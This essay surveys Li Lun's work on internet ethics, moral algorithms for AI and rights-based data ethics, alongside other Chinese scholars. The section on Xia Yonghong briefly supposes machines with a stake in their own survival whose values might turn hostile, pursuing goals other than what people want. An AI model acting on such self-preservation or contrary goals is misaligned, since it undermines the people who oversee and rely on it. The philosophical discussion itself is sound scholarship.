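# Li Lun (李伦) on AI ethics and the ethical governance of AI in China

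## Li Lun's career and early work on internet ethics

Li Lun (李伦) is a Chinese philosopher who works on the ethics of science and technology, a branch of applied ethics about how people should build and use technical systems. He began around 2000 with internet ethics, when the main issues were computer viruses, junk mail and pirated software, and later moved on to data, algorithms and artificial intelligence.

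Li was born in 1965 in Shaoyang, Hunan. He holds a doctorate in philosophy and is a graduate of Hunan Normal University in Changsha. By the start of 2005 he was a professor at that university's Institute of Ethics, and a 2008 book chapter still lists him there. He later moved to Dalian University of Technology in the north-east, which lists him as dean of its School of Humanities. The university also names him as director in its joint description of two research centres, one for technology ethics and management and the other for the ethical, legal and social issues of big data and AI. His staff page lists him as a professor and doctoral supervisor, and the publications on it include *The relationship between body donation and attitudes toward death and altruism* (2025). In March 2022 he began a year-long Dalian University of Technology project for Liaoning province, *辽宁省科技伦理治理现状与对策研究*, on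 how the province governs the ethics of technology.

Li's first field was internet ethics (网络伦理). *网络道德研究现状与趋势*, a 2007 review of the Chinese research by Wu, Wang and Chen, reports a working definition of it as the sum of the moral standards and norms that people ought to follow when they act in cyberspace. Scholars disagreed about whether the subject needed its own discipline. Sha laid out the foreign debate for Chinese readers in *国外信息伦理学研究述评* (2003). The American philosopher James Moor had argued in 1985 that computers let people do things for which no policy exists, and that a new field has to find and fill those gaps. Deborah Johnson thought the problems were better seen as a new species of existing moral problems. Wang took a similar view to Johnson's in *网络伦理*, arguing that internet ethics is not radically different from traditional ethics and should grow out of its general principles.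 Li's early work has something in common with both sides, since he describes the network as quite new but judges it by mostly old principles.

### The network as a second living environment

The picture comes from a paper that Li wrote with Tang Yizhi (唐一之), of the computer department at Hunan University. Tang and Li, in *“网络生态危机”与网络生态伦理初探* (2000) ("A first study of the 'network ecological crisis' and network ecological ethics"), begin from the claim that the network has become humanity's "second living environment". People work, learn, shop and talk there, so its condition affects how well they live. A network ecological crisis, on their definition, arises when people misuse the network so badly that they pollute it, upset its balance, endanger its security and seriously impair its running. (The heading of the paper puts Tang first and the closing note puts Li first, so a reader cannot safely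 credit either of them alone with any part of the argument.)

They list five kinds of damage. The first is information pollution from spam, rumour, pornography and false information, which also waste capacity. The second is insecurity. They count some 15,000 known computer viruses by 1997, and they were writing just after the "Love Bug" worm of 2000, which they say cost the world more than a billion dollars within days. The third is the loss of private space. Their examples here, which have dated the least, are the serial number in Intel's Pentium III chip that others could read remotely, a "back door" in Windows 98, and the digital footprints that every user leaves. They call personal privacy a new currency of the digital economy. The fourth is a glut of information together with a shortage of the information people actually need. The last is the loss of cultural diversity. They argue that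 if every culture on the network becomes alike, people will have little left to share, and the network will decline as a result.

Unlike a virus, whose author did wrong, an information glut can arise from a million people each posting something harmless. Tang and Li put such different problems under one heading because they think the damage has common causes and common features: it is global, spreads almost at once, and is virtual but real.

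Some of the causes are immature technology and slow law, but Tang and Li are interested in the cultural ones. They draw on the American writer Theodore Roszak (*The Cult of Information*) for the idea that people have come to revere information without asking what it is for; admirers of technical skill then treat a successful break-in as a heroic feat. Another source is Steven Levy's history of the hackers, which gives them a six-point creed, including the beliefs that access to computers should be unlimited, all information should be free and people should distrust authority. Tang and Li grant that hackers did much to build the early internet, but object to what happens when people push the creed to extremes. They also blame the way many users still think of the network as a tool or a medium and take "virtual" to mean "imaginary", which leads those users to condemn damage to it far less than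 they would condemn damage to a river.

The paper asserts this diagnosis but has no data on whether people who share the hacker creed do more harm than people who don't. Some of the harm doesn't require the creed at all, since a spammer may simply want to sell something.

### Five principles and one hard case

Tang and Li propose a remedy that combines technology, law and ethics, and they offer five principles. They acknowledge drawing on ecological ethics and bioethics.

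- No harm (无害): whatever anyone does on the network must at least not injure other people or the network itself. They call this the moral minimum and cite Richard Spinello, an American writer on computer ethics. The English term they print beside it, "nonmaleficence", is the standard one in medical ethics.
- Justice (公正): users owe consideration to others, including later generations who will inherit the network. The principle also covers the gap between those who control information and those who lack it, the uneven spread of the internet between countries, and the survival of different cultures.
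- Respect (尊重): the people on a network are persons, and nobody may treat them as digital symbols to manipulate and calculate. Privacy belongs here. Its moral basis is a person's right to control private information, together with other people's respect for it.
- Permission (允许): this comes straight from H. Tristram Engelhardt's *The Foundations of Bioethics*. Engelhardt argued that in a secular society whose members disagree about morals, authority to act on other people can come only from their permission. Entering someone's computer system without authorisation breaks the rule.
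- Sustainable development (可持续发展): every act must be compatible with the network's healthy, continued growth. The phrase belongs to environmental thinking, and the worry behind it was partly commercial, since people in 2000 had begun to fear that the internet was a bubble.

According to Sha, Spinello's three principles are autonomy, no harm and informed consent. So Tang and Li add only justice and sustainability. Their principles of respect and permission are roughly equivalent to autonomy and informed consent, and Engelhardt provides a stronger reason for consent than convenience.

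The paper's best test of how much the five principles can decide is a two-sentence remark on "free" services. People online often have to hand over details about their family, tastes, health and career. Tang and Li ask whether providing a free service therefore gives the provider unlimited rights, or whether the provider must still respect its users' rights. They answer that the practice is essentially paternalism, which medical ethics condemned long ago.

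Calling this paternalism looks wrong. A paternalist overrides someone's choice for that person's own good, as a doctor does by hiding a diagnosis from a patient. A company that collects addresses to sell them is not acting for the user's good. Their other remark, that privacy is a currency, fits better, because users exchange their privacy for the service without being shown what they are giving up.

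The paper's principles are more useful than its diagnosis, although Tang and Li don't apply them one by one. Under the principle of no harm, a provider does wrong only if the data later hurt someone. A user who clicks "agree" has given permission, at least on paper, and the permission principle as they state it doesn't require that the user understood the terms or had any real alternative. Respect goes further, because it forbids treating people as symbols to calculate even when they have agreed to the terms. Justice raises the question of who ends up holding the information. Sustainable development could support either side, because if data fund the services that keep people online, a provider could defend itself by citing the healthy growth of the network. The paper has no rule for such conflicts. It calls no harm the minimum and makes the network's continued development the highest aim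 of the fifth principle, which leaves respect and permission somewhere in between. Li's later rights-based data ethics takes a clearer position on these conflicts.

Li continued the theme in a book, *鼠标下的德性* ("Virtue under the Mouse"), which Jiangxi People's Publishing House in Nanchang published in 2002. Wu and colleagues cite it for the view that "rule by virtue" and self-discipline would be a good way to bring order to cyberspace. One citation is limited evidence of what the whole book argues, but this view agrees with the 2000 paper, in which Tang and Li reason that defenders and intruders will keep outdoing each other technically, so much depends on people accepting their responsibilities unprompted. Wu and colleagues note that moral rules have a weaker hold online because it is hard to find ones that everyone on the network accepts. They want norms that people can apply in practice,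 alongside legislation as a firmer standard.

### Sorting a problem before judging it

In January 2005, Li and the master's student Chen Tao (陈韬) published *“网恋”及其伦理问题辨析*, a three-page article on falling in love online, then a common worry among Chinese newspapers and parents. Li and Chen (2005) decline to praise or condemn online love as a whole. Their abstract separates "Cyberlove I", love conducted through the internet, from "Cyberlove II", love that exists purely online. They then divide the ethical problems into three numbered types and argue that different types call for different responses. Li's later four-part scheme for AI ethics shows the same habit of drawing distinctions.

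Two invented cases show why sorting helps. Someone who conceals a marriage from a partner met in a chat room does the same wrong as someone who conceals it from a partner met at work, so the internet is incidental. Someone who has withdrawn from everyone offline into a romance that neither side means to take further has a different problem, perhaps closer to internet addiction, one of the paper's keywords. A single verdict on "online romance" would be wrong about at least one of these cases, though sorting them does not settle what the verdict on each should be.

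*“数字困境”与网络知识产权伦理原则* (2008) applies the same procedure to a harder subject, the "digital dilemma" in intellectual property. Li borrows the term from Spinello. The familiar side of the dilemma is that the internet makes copying easy, so authors lose control of their work. The less noticed side is that the same technology lets owners control access far more tightly than print did, by passwords or, as some had proposed, by requiring authorisation each time a browser loads a page. Li thinks people who see only the loss of control end up demanding ever stronger protection, while people who see only the tighter control start to excuse piracy.

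Each side then yields a principle. Owners deserve respect for their intellectual property, and Li gives three arguments for this that he also takes from Spinello. Locke held that people have a right to the product of their labour. Hegel treated property as an expression of personality. The utilitarian argument is that if Windows costs about $500 million to develop and almost nothing to copy, no firm will make it unless the law stops rivals from copying it. The public deserves respect for free sharing, because intellectual property rights are limited in time and place and exist partly so that knowledge will circulate. Li adds that sharing freely does not have to mean sharing free of charge, a useful distinction that English blurs. A third principle, balance, mediates between the two.

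Li's argument about balance is shaky. Early in the chapter he writes that network technology favours owners, because it gives them new markets and new means of control. Later he writes that each new technology, from printing to the internet, has naturally favoured users, and that this is why most revisions of the law strengthen protection. Both claims may be true of different works or periods, but the principle of restoring balance is of little use to lawmakers unless they can tell which side has gained.

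### What should "return" to Chinese technology ethics

Between those two papers, Li wrote up a conference in Zhangjiajie, Hunan, where 41 invited delegates met from 24 to 27 September 2005 to discuss cloning, organ transplants, the environment, engineering, nanotechnology and cyberspace. In *中国科技伦理研究范式回归的契机* (2005), he called the conference an opportunity for the "return of the research paradigm" in Chinese technology ethics.

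He was referring to both who took part and how they worked. Ethicists and scientists in China had hardly talked to each other, and even general ethicists and medical ethicists seldom met. At Zhangjiajie they met with philosophers of science, and disagreed. According to Li, scientists had complained that technology ethics never got to the actual problem, while philosophers had complained that it lacked depth. The papers at Zhangjiajie combined cases with theory, sometimes in the work of a single person. Li admits that the attempt may have been immature.

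"Return" is an odd word for this, since Li describes no earlier time when the groups worked together. He says that the subject requires the mixture and that scholars had neglected it, so the return is to a standard more than to an earlier practice. The evidence for a turning point is also modest. The two scientists he singles out, Chen Dayuan and Zhang Sizhong, both worked in the life sciences, and he mentions no computer scientist. In computing, the 2000 paper, by an ethicist and a member of a computer department, was already an example of the collaboration he hoped for.

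Li's own talk in Zhangjiajie was on free software, which anyone may study, change and pass on. He asked how such an idealistic movement could arise while science was becoming more commercial, and answered that it was an attempt to revive the ethos of science in software. Five years earlier, he and Tang had listed the belief that all information should be free among the root causes of the internet's problems. The two positions can be reconciled, because he and Tang were criticizing the extreme form of that belief, but his emphasis had changed greatly.

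### Does the ecological picture create any duties?

In another talk at the conference, Liu Huajie of Peking University discussed the step from "is" to "ought" in environmental ethics. He argued, in Li's summary, that logic and the results of natural science cannot by themselves justify a moral judgement. This argument, if correct, applies equally to the ethics of networks, so it bears directly on the 2000 paper.

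Tang and Li argue roughly that people now live partly on the network, and that it stays fit to live in only while people and information are in a dynamic balance. Because misuse upsets this balance, and technology and law cannot restore it alone, they conclude that people should care for the network as they should care for the Earth. Their premises are all descriptive, so the conclusion needs a further one, something like "people ought not to spoil the places where others live". That is a good premise, but it concerns what people owe each other and would apply equally to other shared places.

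The analogy also has weak points. Liu Fusen of Jilin University told the same conference that humans can stand in an ethical relation to nature because the two share the value of life. A computer network is not alive, so his basis for a duty to nature does not extend to it. "Balance" is also vaguer here than in biology. Nobody knows how much information is too much, and engineers can rebuild a network in ways that are impossible for a climate. Tang and Li also require the network's development to be "healthy", a word that already contains the moral judgement.

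Still, thinking of the network as an environment is useful because it shows how millions of trivial acts can ruin a place that everyone uses, and why the victims may be unable to identify a culprit. The no-harm principle doesn't capture this, because it applies to acts one at a time, and a single junk message harms almost nobody. The comparison may also change attitudes, which is what Tang and Li most wanted from it. But it cannot show how to divide responsibility. Tang and Li call for governments, companies, individuals and other countries to join in, without settling how much each should do.

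Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who also spoke in Zhangjiajie, kept the ecological vocabulary but proposed a different basis for an ethics of cyberspace, justice within the information ecology. He began with the information interface and the identities people take on through information, then discussed the structure of knowledge and power in cyberspace and the relation between information rights and responsibilities. Under this kind of ethics, the user of a "free" service has a claim against a particular company even if nothing has upset the balance of the network.

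## A conscience for machines and for the people who make them

In 2018 Li applied his habit of sorting problems to artificial intelligence. He and Sun Baoxue (孙保学) published *给人工智能一颗“良芯（良心）”* ("Give AI a good chip (conscience)") in the ninth issue of *教学与研究* ("Teaching and Research") that year. The title puns on 良心, the Chinese word for conscience, which literally means "good heart". Replacing 心 ("heart") with 芯 ("chip") gives 良芯, "good chip", which is also pronounced *liángxīn*.

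In the abstract, Li and Sun derive a research programme from the pun. They hold that AI should rest on human values and aim at human welfare, and that this requires attention to both the machine's chip and the human heart. Neither is enough alone, since well-meaning people can build a machine that makes bad decisions, and a bad employer can misuse one that makes good decisions. Work on the chip involves the study of moral algorithms (道德算法), procedures built into a machine so that its decisions respect moral requirements. Work on the heart includes design ethics (设计伦理), which covers the duties of the people who develop AI, and social ethics (社会伦理), which covers how people use AI and how it affects society. Li and Sun assign the underlying questions, such as whether a machine can be responsible for anything, to a moral philosophy of AI.

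The starting point, promoting human welfare, is uncontroversial in China. It also comes first among the six basic requirements in *新一代人工智能伦理规范* (2021), the ethical norms that a national committee on AI governance issued three years later. This starting point goes further than the principles Li and Tang Yizhi had proposed for the internet, where the moral minimum was to do no harm.

The four parts raise different questions about a driverless car that rounds a bend and finds a pedestrian crossing against the lights, too close for it to stop. A moral algorithm has to settle whether the car should brake in its lane or swerve towards a wall and put the passenger at risk. It also has to settle routine decisions, such as how much room to leave a cyclist. Design ethics concerns whether the engineers tested the sensors at night and kept records from which an investigator could reconstruct the decision.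 Social ethics covers who pays for the injury, what happens to taxi drivers, and who may look at the record of where the passengers went. Moral philosophy covers whether it makes sense to blame the car, and whether the choice between wall and pedestrian has a right answer that somebody could write down.

A car could drive impeccably on software that its makers trained on journeys recorded without anyone's consent. It would pass on one count and fail on another, which is the practical argument for keeping the parts separate. They are not independent, though, because an engineer can hardly program a car to swerve before somebody has decided who should bear the risk.

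### What other researchers put under the headings

Xie Hongming, Chen Liang and Yang Yingnan (2019) use the same four headings in *如何认识人工智能的伦理冲突?*, a review based on 298 articles published between 1997 and 2018. They credit the headings to a talk Li gave in 2018 at the fourth national symposium on cyberethics and AI ethics, not to the paper, and they do not credit Sun. The only work by Li in their references is a different article, on the "Truman effect" of life inside a data machine.

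Xie and his co-authors also change what the headings mean. Under moral algorithms, they mostly discuss how biased data and programmers' choices produce unfair decisions about prices, credit or policing, and what might reduce the unfairness. They cover building moral rules into machines under design ethics, though one would expect to find it under moral algorithms. In their account, designers identify the norms of the community that a system will serve, embed them, and then check that the result is compatible with human ethics. Their examples include two early programs, "Jeremy", which follows Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, and "W.D.", which follows the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties that hold unless a weightier duty overrides them.

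Because people design every algorithm, the line between the machine's conscience (the chip) and its makers' conscience (the heart) is less clear than the pun suggests. The best way to separate them is probably to ask what one is judging. A car's behaviour on the road is a matter for moral algorithms, while the conduct of the people who released the car is a matter for design ethics.

In *在伦理之前* ("Before Ethical Thoughts"), Xu Meng argues that some of these problems should be treated, at least at first, as technical rather than ethical. Xu counts bias, opacity and dependence on data as inborn defects of machine learning and thinks that condemning them as moral failings asks too much of a technology. Suppose a car is slow to recognise people in dark clothing because few appeared in its training data. Xu is right that nobody need have been callous. But once the engineers know about the defect,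 they face a moral decision about whether to sell the car.

Li and Sun's headings have not become standard. Sun Yujia and colleagues (2025), in *人工智能伦理问题与治理对策综述研究*, divide the field by what AI does: gathering data, classifying and predicting, working as an agent or study adviser, and keeping people company. This makes it easier to see whom AI affects, while Li and Sun's division is more helpful for seeing who should address the problems.

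The edited volume *人工智能与新伦理* ("AI and the New Ethics") is a weaker guide to Li's own position than the joint paper, because the chapters of such a book present different authors' views.

### What would a moral algorithm contain?

In Li and Sun's modest definition, quoted by Yan Ruifeng (2023) in *算法设计伦理治理的立场、争论与对策*, moral algorithms are those that are morally acceptable or ethical and that make the decisions of autonomous systems highly reliable and safe. In this sense, they are a basic principle and a "technical bottom line" for the functional safety of AI.

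The definition combines functional safety with moral acceptability, but a system can have the first without the second. A pricing algorithm that charges loyal customers more than new ones may never malfunction or put anyone in physical danger, yet many people would call it unfair. "Functional safety" is an engineer's term for protection against harm from malfunction, so it does not cover this unfairness. Only the phrase "morally acceptable" could rule the algorithm out, and the definition does not specify to whom a system must be acceptable.

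Yan discusses the definition under duty-based ethics, one of four stances that designers take, along with utility, contract and virtue. Yan considers it reasonable to build morality into algorithms, but worries that this easily leads to the mistaken idea that the machine has "complete moral agency". Yan also thinks that designers who care only about following the right rules will neglect results. Li and Sun can answer both points from the definition itself, because a technical floor does not make the machine an agent and safety is a matter of results.

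Deciding what a machine's conscience should contain is the harder problem. The philosopher JeeLoo Liu makes one detailed proposal in "Confucian Robotic Ethics", which appeared in Chinese translation in 2018. Hou Naizhen (2022) describes it in *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*, a Japanese survey of Chinese work on AI ethics. Liu turns each of three virtues from the *Analects* into a rule.

- Loyalty (忠): a robot must above all fulfil the role assigned to it.
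- Reciprocity (恕): when other options exist, it must not act in ways that cause people the greatest discomfort or that they least want.
- Humaneness (仁): within those limits, it must help people who are trying to become better, and refuse to help with anything evil.

The role of a driverless car is to carry its passengers safely, so Liu's car would not sacrifice them by hitting a tree to save several pedestrians. Liu sees this as an advantage over a utilitarian car. The public might approve of a car that sacrificed its passengers to save more people, but few would buy one.

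According to Hou, two Chinese critics were unconvinced. Wu Tongli objected that such dilemmas leave out too much, since a car might well have reason to put a pregnant pedestrian or a child ahead of its passengers. Wu called Liu's approach "idealised rule-ism", the belief that one can write rules for every moral situation and that a machine that follows them is morally safe. Fang Xudong thought that putting the assigned role first would produce moral indifference. In the Confucian classic *Mencius*, anyone who sees a small child about to fall into a well feels alarm and moves to help, but a robot that ranks its job above everything else might keep sweeping the yard instead of helping the child.

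Xu Yingjin of Fudan University doubts that a better theory would help. Xu (2022), in *边沁、罗尔斯与分配正义的算法化研究*, argues that programmers cannot turn the theories of Bentham or John Rawls, or the virtue tradition, into an algorithm that fully automates the distribution of social resources. Xu finds it consoling that human beings therefore keep a role in such decisions.

On driverless cars, Xu, in *人工智能必须考虑风土性因素*, complains that Western researchers go back and forth between duty and utility and overlook local custom. Drivers in different places have different unspoken habits in an emergency. Xu wants Chinese ethicists to survey these habits region by region, and wants future law on fully automated driving to allow for them, partly because such law would be cheaper to enforce. The proposal has some merit, since a car that drives as local people expect is probably safer. But it runs into the gap between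 "is" and "ought", which Liu Huajie had pressed at Zhangjiajie in 2005. A survey might find that drivers in some town habitually swerve towards the cyclist and away from the lorry, but that would not make the habit right.

Li Dashan (李大山) makes the most direct objection to moral algorithms for cars. In an article in the same journal issue as Yan's, he separates first-order from higher-order moral algorithms and argues that automated driving needs no higher-order ones. The issue's editorial note presents this as a reply to the many people calling for moral algorithms. A natural reading is that first-order algorithms cover ordinary careful driving, while a higher-order one would determine whose safety comes first when careful driving is no longer enough.

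On that reading he has a good case. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang, whom Hou also covers, observes that until engineers can build a car that protects both passenger and pedestrian, no rule for choosing between them will satisfy us. That seems a reason to spend the money on brakes and sensors. A car that could identify a true dilemma, with known victims and known odds, would usually have had enough information to slow down earlier.

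Even without the higher-order algorithm, someone at the company still chooses how the car will respond, and a rule such as always braking in its lane affects who gets hurt. Li and Sun could accept Li Dashan's conclusion about the chip, since their definition of a moral algorithm never required a ranking of lives. They could then treat the remaining question as one of design ethics, about what the company owes to people outside the car.

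Other critics object to fixed rules themselves. Feng (2018), in *Does AI Share Same Ethic with Human Being?*, expected many problems from coding abstract moral principles and saw AI ethics as a question of social integration first and a technical one second. Wang Liang, in *情境适应性人工智能道德决策何以可能*, proposes that machines learn from virtuous examples and moral experience, much as people do, because rules written in advance cannot cope with complicated situations. Wang notes that this approach suits machine learning well. The difficulty then moves to choosing the examples, because whoever chooses them has already decided what virtue is. Cheng Haidong, Hu Xiaocong and Chen Fan (2024), in *分布式道德机制*, criticise rule-based, learned and mixed designs alike because all of them rely on a single machine to apply an external norm by itself. They would rather let norms form through interaction among people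 and many machines, and spread the responsibility among them. As in any large organisation, sharing responsibility this way risks leaving no one responsible.

Developers now do some of what these critics wanted. In "An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI" (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It also removed much of the detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This reliance on judgement is closer to a conscience than to Li and Sun's technical bottom line, though OpenAI still sets firm boundaries on that judgement, which serve much the same purpose as the bottom line.

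### Can the machine have a heart of its own?

In Li and Sun's pun, the machine has a chip and people have a heart. The Chinese philosophers Zhang Liang and Yu Quanlin (2024) defend the same kind of division in *机器无心人有心* ("Machines have no heart, people do"), arguing that the gap between mind and machine is unbridgeable. They attribute AI's bias to incomplete databases and unequal design, which expose prejudices that people already had. They also call for a "Chinese heart" in China's AI products, which makes the metaphor national as well as moral.

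Liu Yong'an, one of several writers on this question whom Hou summarises, argues that a moral subject must be conscious. It must have experiences, feel for others and be able to reflect on itself from the inside, whereas present AI only behaves in ways that outsiders describe in such terms. Duan Weiwen reaches a similar conclusion, calling AI a "quasi-subject" because its apparent agency is a functional imitation that people designed. He also wants to distinguish the responsibility of those who control a system from that of its designers.

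On the other side, Wu Tongli holds that an AI which judges situations independently and adjusts its rules to them has real autonomy, though not the human kind, and should count as a moral subject. Yang Tongjin (2020), in *道德关怀范围的持续扩展*, describes how moral concern spread from the family to the tribe, to all humanity, and then to animals and nature. Yang points out that robot ethics continues this expansion by treating robots as things that may be owed moral treatment, and social robots with moral functions as agents too. Luo Ao and Li Tao, in *基于道德调节机制的人工智能责任伦理何以可能*, describe AI's progression from tool to collaborating subject to "quasi-subject". They use the last term because AI already shapes how people perceive and act.

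Much of this debate is about what the word "subject" requires. Liu Yong'an requires inner experience, while Wu requires a certain competence, so they could agree on everything a robot does and still disagree about whether it is a subject. Luo and Li Tao's reason for calling AI a quasi-subject is weaker than Wu's, since a road also shapes how people move and nobody holds the road responsible.

Dai Yibin's position, again as reported by Hou, is more interesting for Li and Sun. Dai denies that a robot can be a moral agent, because it has no mental states, but thinks it might become a moral patient, something that people can wrong. He draws on the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that obligation arises from the face of another person. A robot would have this status only in limited cases, for instance when a care robot has learned language and actively attends to an old person, or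 when someone has grown attached to a robot that talks.

For most purposes Li and Sun can leave the dispute open. An investigator can ask whether a car's decision was acceptable, and whether its makers were negligent, without knowing if the car has an inner life. Duan's separation of control from design is more useful for these questions than any theory of consciousness. But Li and Sun made moral philosophy the foundation of the other three parts, so the dispute still matters. If Dai or Yang is right, welfare is no longer a purely human matter, and the premise that AI should aim at human welfare would need a supporting argument, which it has so far lacked.

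### Living with machines that have their own values

Xia Yonghong of Beijing Normal University disputes the other premise, that AI should rest on human values. The project of making it do so is usually called value alignment (价值对齐). Yue and Tian, in *Moral Machine and the Moral Prospect of Value Alignment*, say its core is closing a "value gap" that artificial moral agents face. Xia (2025), in *人工智能伦理治理范式*, thinks alignment is undesirable and, with existing methods, impossible.

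Aligning machines with human values is undesirable because there is no single set of human values. People in the same society disagree, and people may find shameful what others admired a century earlier. Forcing machines to follow one set would tend to entrench the values that already dominate, and could give more power to whoever operates the machines.

The argument for impossibility concerns common sense. Most of what people know about behaving well is skill that nobody has written down, such as how close to stand to a stranger in a lift or how to move a frail patient gently. Even a machine that had all this knowledge would have to work out which parts mattered at a given moment. Xia borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a robot has to fetch a battery from a room. The battery is on a trolley with a time bomb, so the robot wheels both out and the bomb explodes.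 An improved robot works through the consequences of its actions and is still considering the colour of the room when the bomb goes off. A third robot tries to sort the relevant consequences from the irrelevant ones and runs out of time.

Following the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Xia argues that people can tell which facts matter and ignore the rest because their bodies have needs and vulnerabilities. A machine with the same ability would therefore need a fragile body and a stake in its own survival. Its values would then come from its own life and might be hostile to ours.

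For such machines, Xia proposes "value symbiosis" (价值共生), which has two principles. Under mutual benefit, each side does well only if the other does. Designers could make machines prefer deserts, leaving the sunny plains to people, or arrange for people to produce the electricity that machines run on. Under mutual recognition, each side accepts that the other has worth beyond its usefulness. Xia includes this second principle because people have often fought over religion and status when they had no material reason to, and machines with convictions might do the same.

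Part of this has dated quickly, because current language models have learned many unwritten conventions from text and can tell that someone who asks for water does not want the house flooded. That weakens the claim that a machine needs a body to understand what people mean. It does not address the other danger Xia distinguishes, that a machine might understand what people want and pursue something else.

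The remedy seems closer to alignment than Xia suggests. People would have to give the machines their liking for deserts and their capacity for empathy, and make sure their abilities never become more general than those of humans (another of Xia's conditions). These are values and limits that humans choose for machines, largely for human safety. Li and Sun could fairly reply that this is design ethics, and that designers must first ask why they should build a machine that has to struggle to survive. Xia presents the choice as either halting innovation or pressing on while adjusting to each new risk. According to Hou, Du Yanyong had already suggested a middle course in 2016, which was to restrict where people use AI and how intelligent they allow it to become.

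Because symbiosis and alignment suit different technologies, Xia does not claim that symbiosis is better in general. Xia also concedes that symbiosis may bring its own risks, such as the decline of human abilities.

The objection about plural values is harder to answer. Li and Sun write of "human values" as if it were clear which values these are, but Chinese drivers may not even agree about which way to swerve. Nor can a machine simply learn the answer by watching people, which is what the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes in a scheme that Xia discusses. In the later paper *超越“反向适应”*, Li and Liu Mengdi (2025) describe "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their wishes to suit algorithms. If people do this, a machine that studies their behaviour will partly be learning the effects of other machines.

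## Human rights and human purposes against rule by data and algorithms

Li wrote about what happens when people give up their data before he wrote about people adapting to algorithms. In 2018, the same year as his paper with Sun, he published a three-page article on the "Truman effect" (楚门效应) in the journal *探索与争鸣* ("Exploration and Free Views"). Its title calls dataism (数据主义) the "ideology" of a data megamachine and names a rights-based data ethics (基于权利的数据伦理) as the alternative. Dataism is the view that data and its free flow are the highest value and that human choices should yield to them. Li's alternative starts from the rights of the people the data describe.

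The effect takes its name from the film *The Truman Show* (1998). As Public Discourse retells the story, a corporation adopts Truman Burbank as an infant and raises him on an enormous film set that looks like an American town. His parents, friends and neighbours are all actors, and audiences around the world watch his life as a live soap opera. In the end he opens a door painted like the sky, takes a bow and leaves.

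Xie and his co-authors explain the effect in their review's section on privacy. They use the terms of Li's title there but cite his article only elsewhere, so the wording may be their own. They write that privacy problems are essentially the misuse of data and the violation of rights over it, and that in the extreme case the result may be a data megamachine (数据巨机器). The American historian Lewis Mumford used "megamachine" for a society organised so rigidly that people become its working parts, as he thought the builders of the pyramids had. A data megamachine would use records of what everyone does to organise them in this way.

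The Truman effect therefore violates consumers' autonomy without their knowledge. In Truman's town, everyone except Truman is an actor. According to Xie and his co-authors, everyone in the data machine is both Truman and an actor, and no one is himself. Someone who reviews a restaurant online, for instance, is watched as a customer and also helps shape what the next customer sees.

The comparison is weaker on ignorance, because most people with a phone know roughly that companies track them. Wong, in *It's Merely Controlled*, reads the film as a forecast of surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from records of people's behaviour, which is now widely known. People usually don't know the particular inferences companies make about them, for example that an insurer has guessed at an illness from their shopping. Li's term fits such cases better than it fits tracking in general.

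Dataism is an "ideology" in roughly the Marxist sense, a set of ideas that makes an arrangement of power look natural or good. As Xie and his co-authors describe it, dataism calls for absolute sharing of data, which they grant might make society more efficient. People who believe in it will hand over their data without anyone forcing them. Yuval Noah Harari, whose *Homo Deus* (2016) made the word widely known, observed that dataism gives freedom of information to information itself, whereas freedom of expression belongs to people. Li's alternative gives freedom of information back to people. He and Tang had already criticised the worship of information in 2000.

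Someone can hold the view for decent reasons. A doctor, for example, may want to pool every patient's records to find a cure. Moulaison, in *Dialektik des Dataismus; or, a Critical Examination of the “Dataist” Moment*, treats dataism as a new attempt at enlightenment that promises to reveal how the world works but runs into the same troubles as earlier attempts.

### Rights over data, and what kind of rights

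A rights-based data ethics therefore can't simply oppose sharing. Xie and his co-authors want data to be shared under rules, an end to "data islands" (stores of data that institutions don't share with each other), transparent algorithms and a fairer balance of data rights between users and institutions. Suppose one hospital sends a patient's records to another that is about to operate, and a third hospital sells them to an insurer. A consistent dataist would welcome both transfers. On Li's approach, the first is probably fine, but the second is wrong unless the patient has really agreed.

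This also gives a clearer answer to the case of the "free" service, which Tang and Li left open in 2000. If rights come first, growth and efficiency are reasons to ask users for data, but they don't justify taking it without their consent.

Wang Chen (2026), in *“数据石油论”隐喻叙事的三重逻辑批判*, instead finds the ideology in the slogan that data is the new oil. Talk of "refining" data hides the human work that went into it. Calling data a "resource" suggests that it had no owner, so whoever collects it first may keep it. The last step is monopoly through control of the whole chain of digital systems. Wang Chen wants the people to own, share and govern data in common, and so sees more sharing as part of the solution, whereas Xie and his co-authors, in their account of dataism, see unlimited sharing as the problem. They may agree about the hospitals, but they would disagree about a patient who refuses to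 let a public research institute have the records, a refusal that a rights-based ethics has to take seriously.

How seriously to take people's rights over their data depends on what kind of rights they are. Zheng Xianjun (2024), in *论数据权利保护的宪法规范逻辑*, argues that people own their data and may dispose of it, and that this is a constitutional right that protects them against the state as well as against companies. Any limit on the right must be proportionate, and personal dignity is the test of whether someone has violated its core. Liu Zhiqiang takes a narrower view in *论“数字人权”不构成第四代人权*. He considers it beyond doubt that people have rights over their data, since article 1037 of China's Civil Code lets them consult, copy, correct and delete personal information. But he denies that "digital human rights" are a new generation of human rights, or even a useful subcategory, because he thinks they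 lack a moral foundation of their own and fail the tests of human dignity and minimum necessity.

The dispute matters for free services. Owners can sell what they own, so if data rights are only property rights, a user who trades a contact list for a game has exercised a right and has no complaint, though the friends on the list might. If the rights protect dignity, some trades are wrong even when the user clicks "agree". Li's talk of people's autonomy fits dignity better than property, though "rights-based" is compatible with both.

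In *数字时代“人”之法学概念的调整*, Cheng Mai (2024) questions the concept of the person behind these arguments. Traditional law assumes a rational individual who decides for himself, but in the digital age people find it harder to keep any space for self-government and seem to be losing their monopoly on reason. Cheng wants lawyers to give up the human-centred view of technology and aim for harmonious coexistence between society and technical systems. But Cheng also wants more protection for people's emotional needs and a system of human rights for the digital age. It is hard to see whose interests, except people's, would justify those rights. And if self-government is becoming harder, that could equally be a reason to protect it more.

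### From rights to purposes

In 2019 Li and Huang Guan (黄关) published an article on dataism and humanist data ethics (*数据主义与人本主义数据伦理*). The change from "rights-based" to "humanist" in the titles may be only one of emphasis, but a broader humanism might address a problem that rights do not. A right to choose protects whatever a person chooses, but it helps little if years of using a system have changed what the person wants. Twenty years after *The Truman Show*, Public Discourse asked whether we would still want Truman to leave. If he knew about the cameras and stayed because he had come to like them, he would have no complaint about secrecy.

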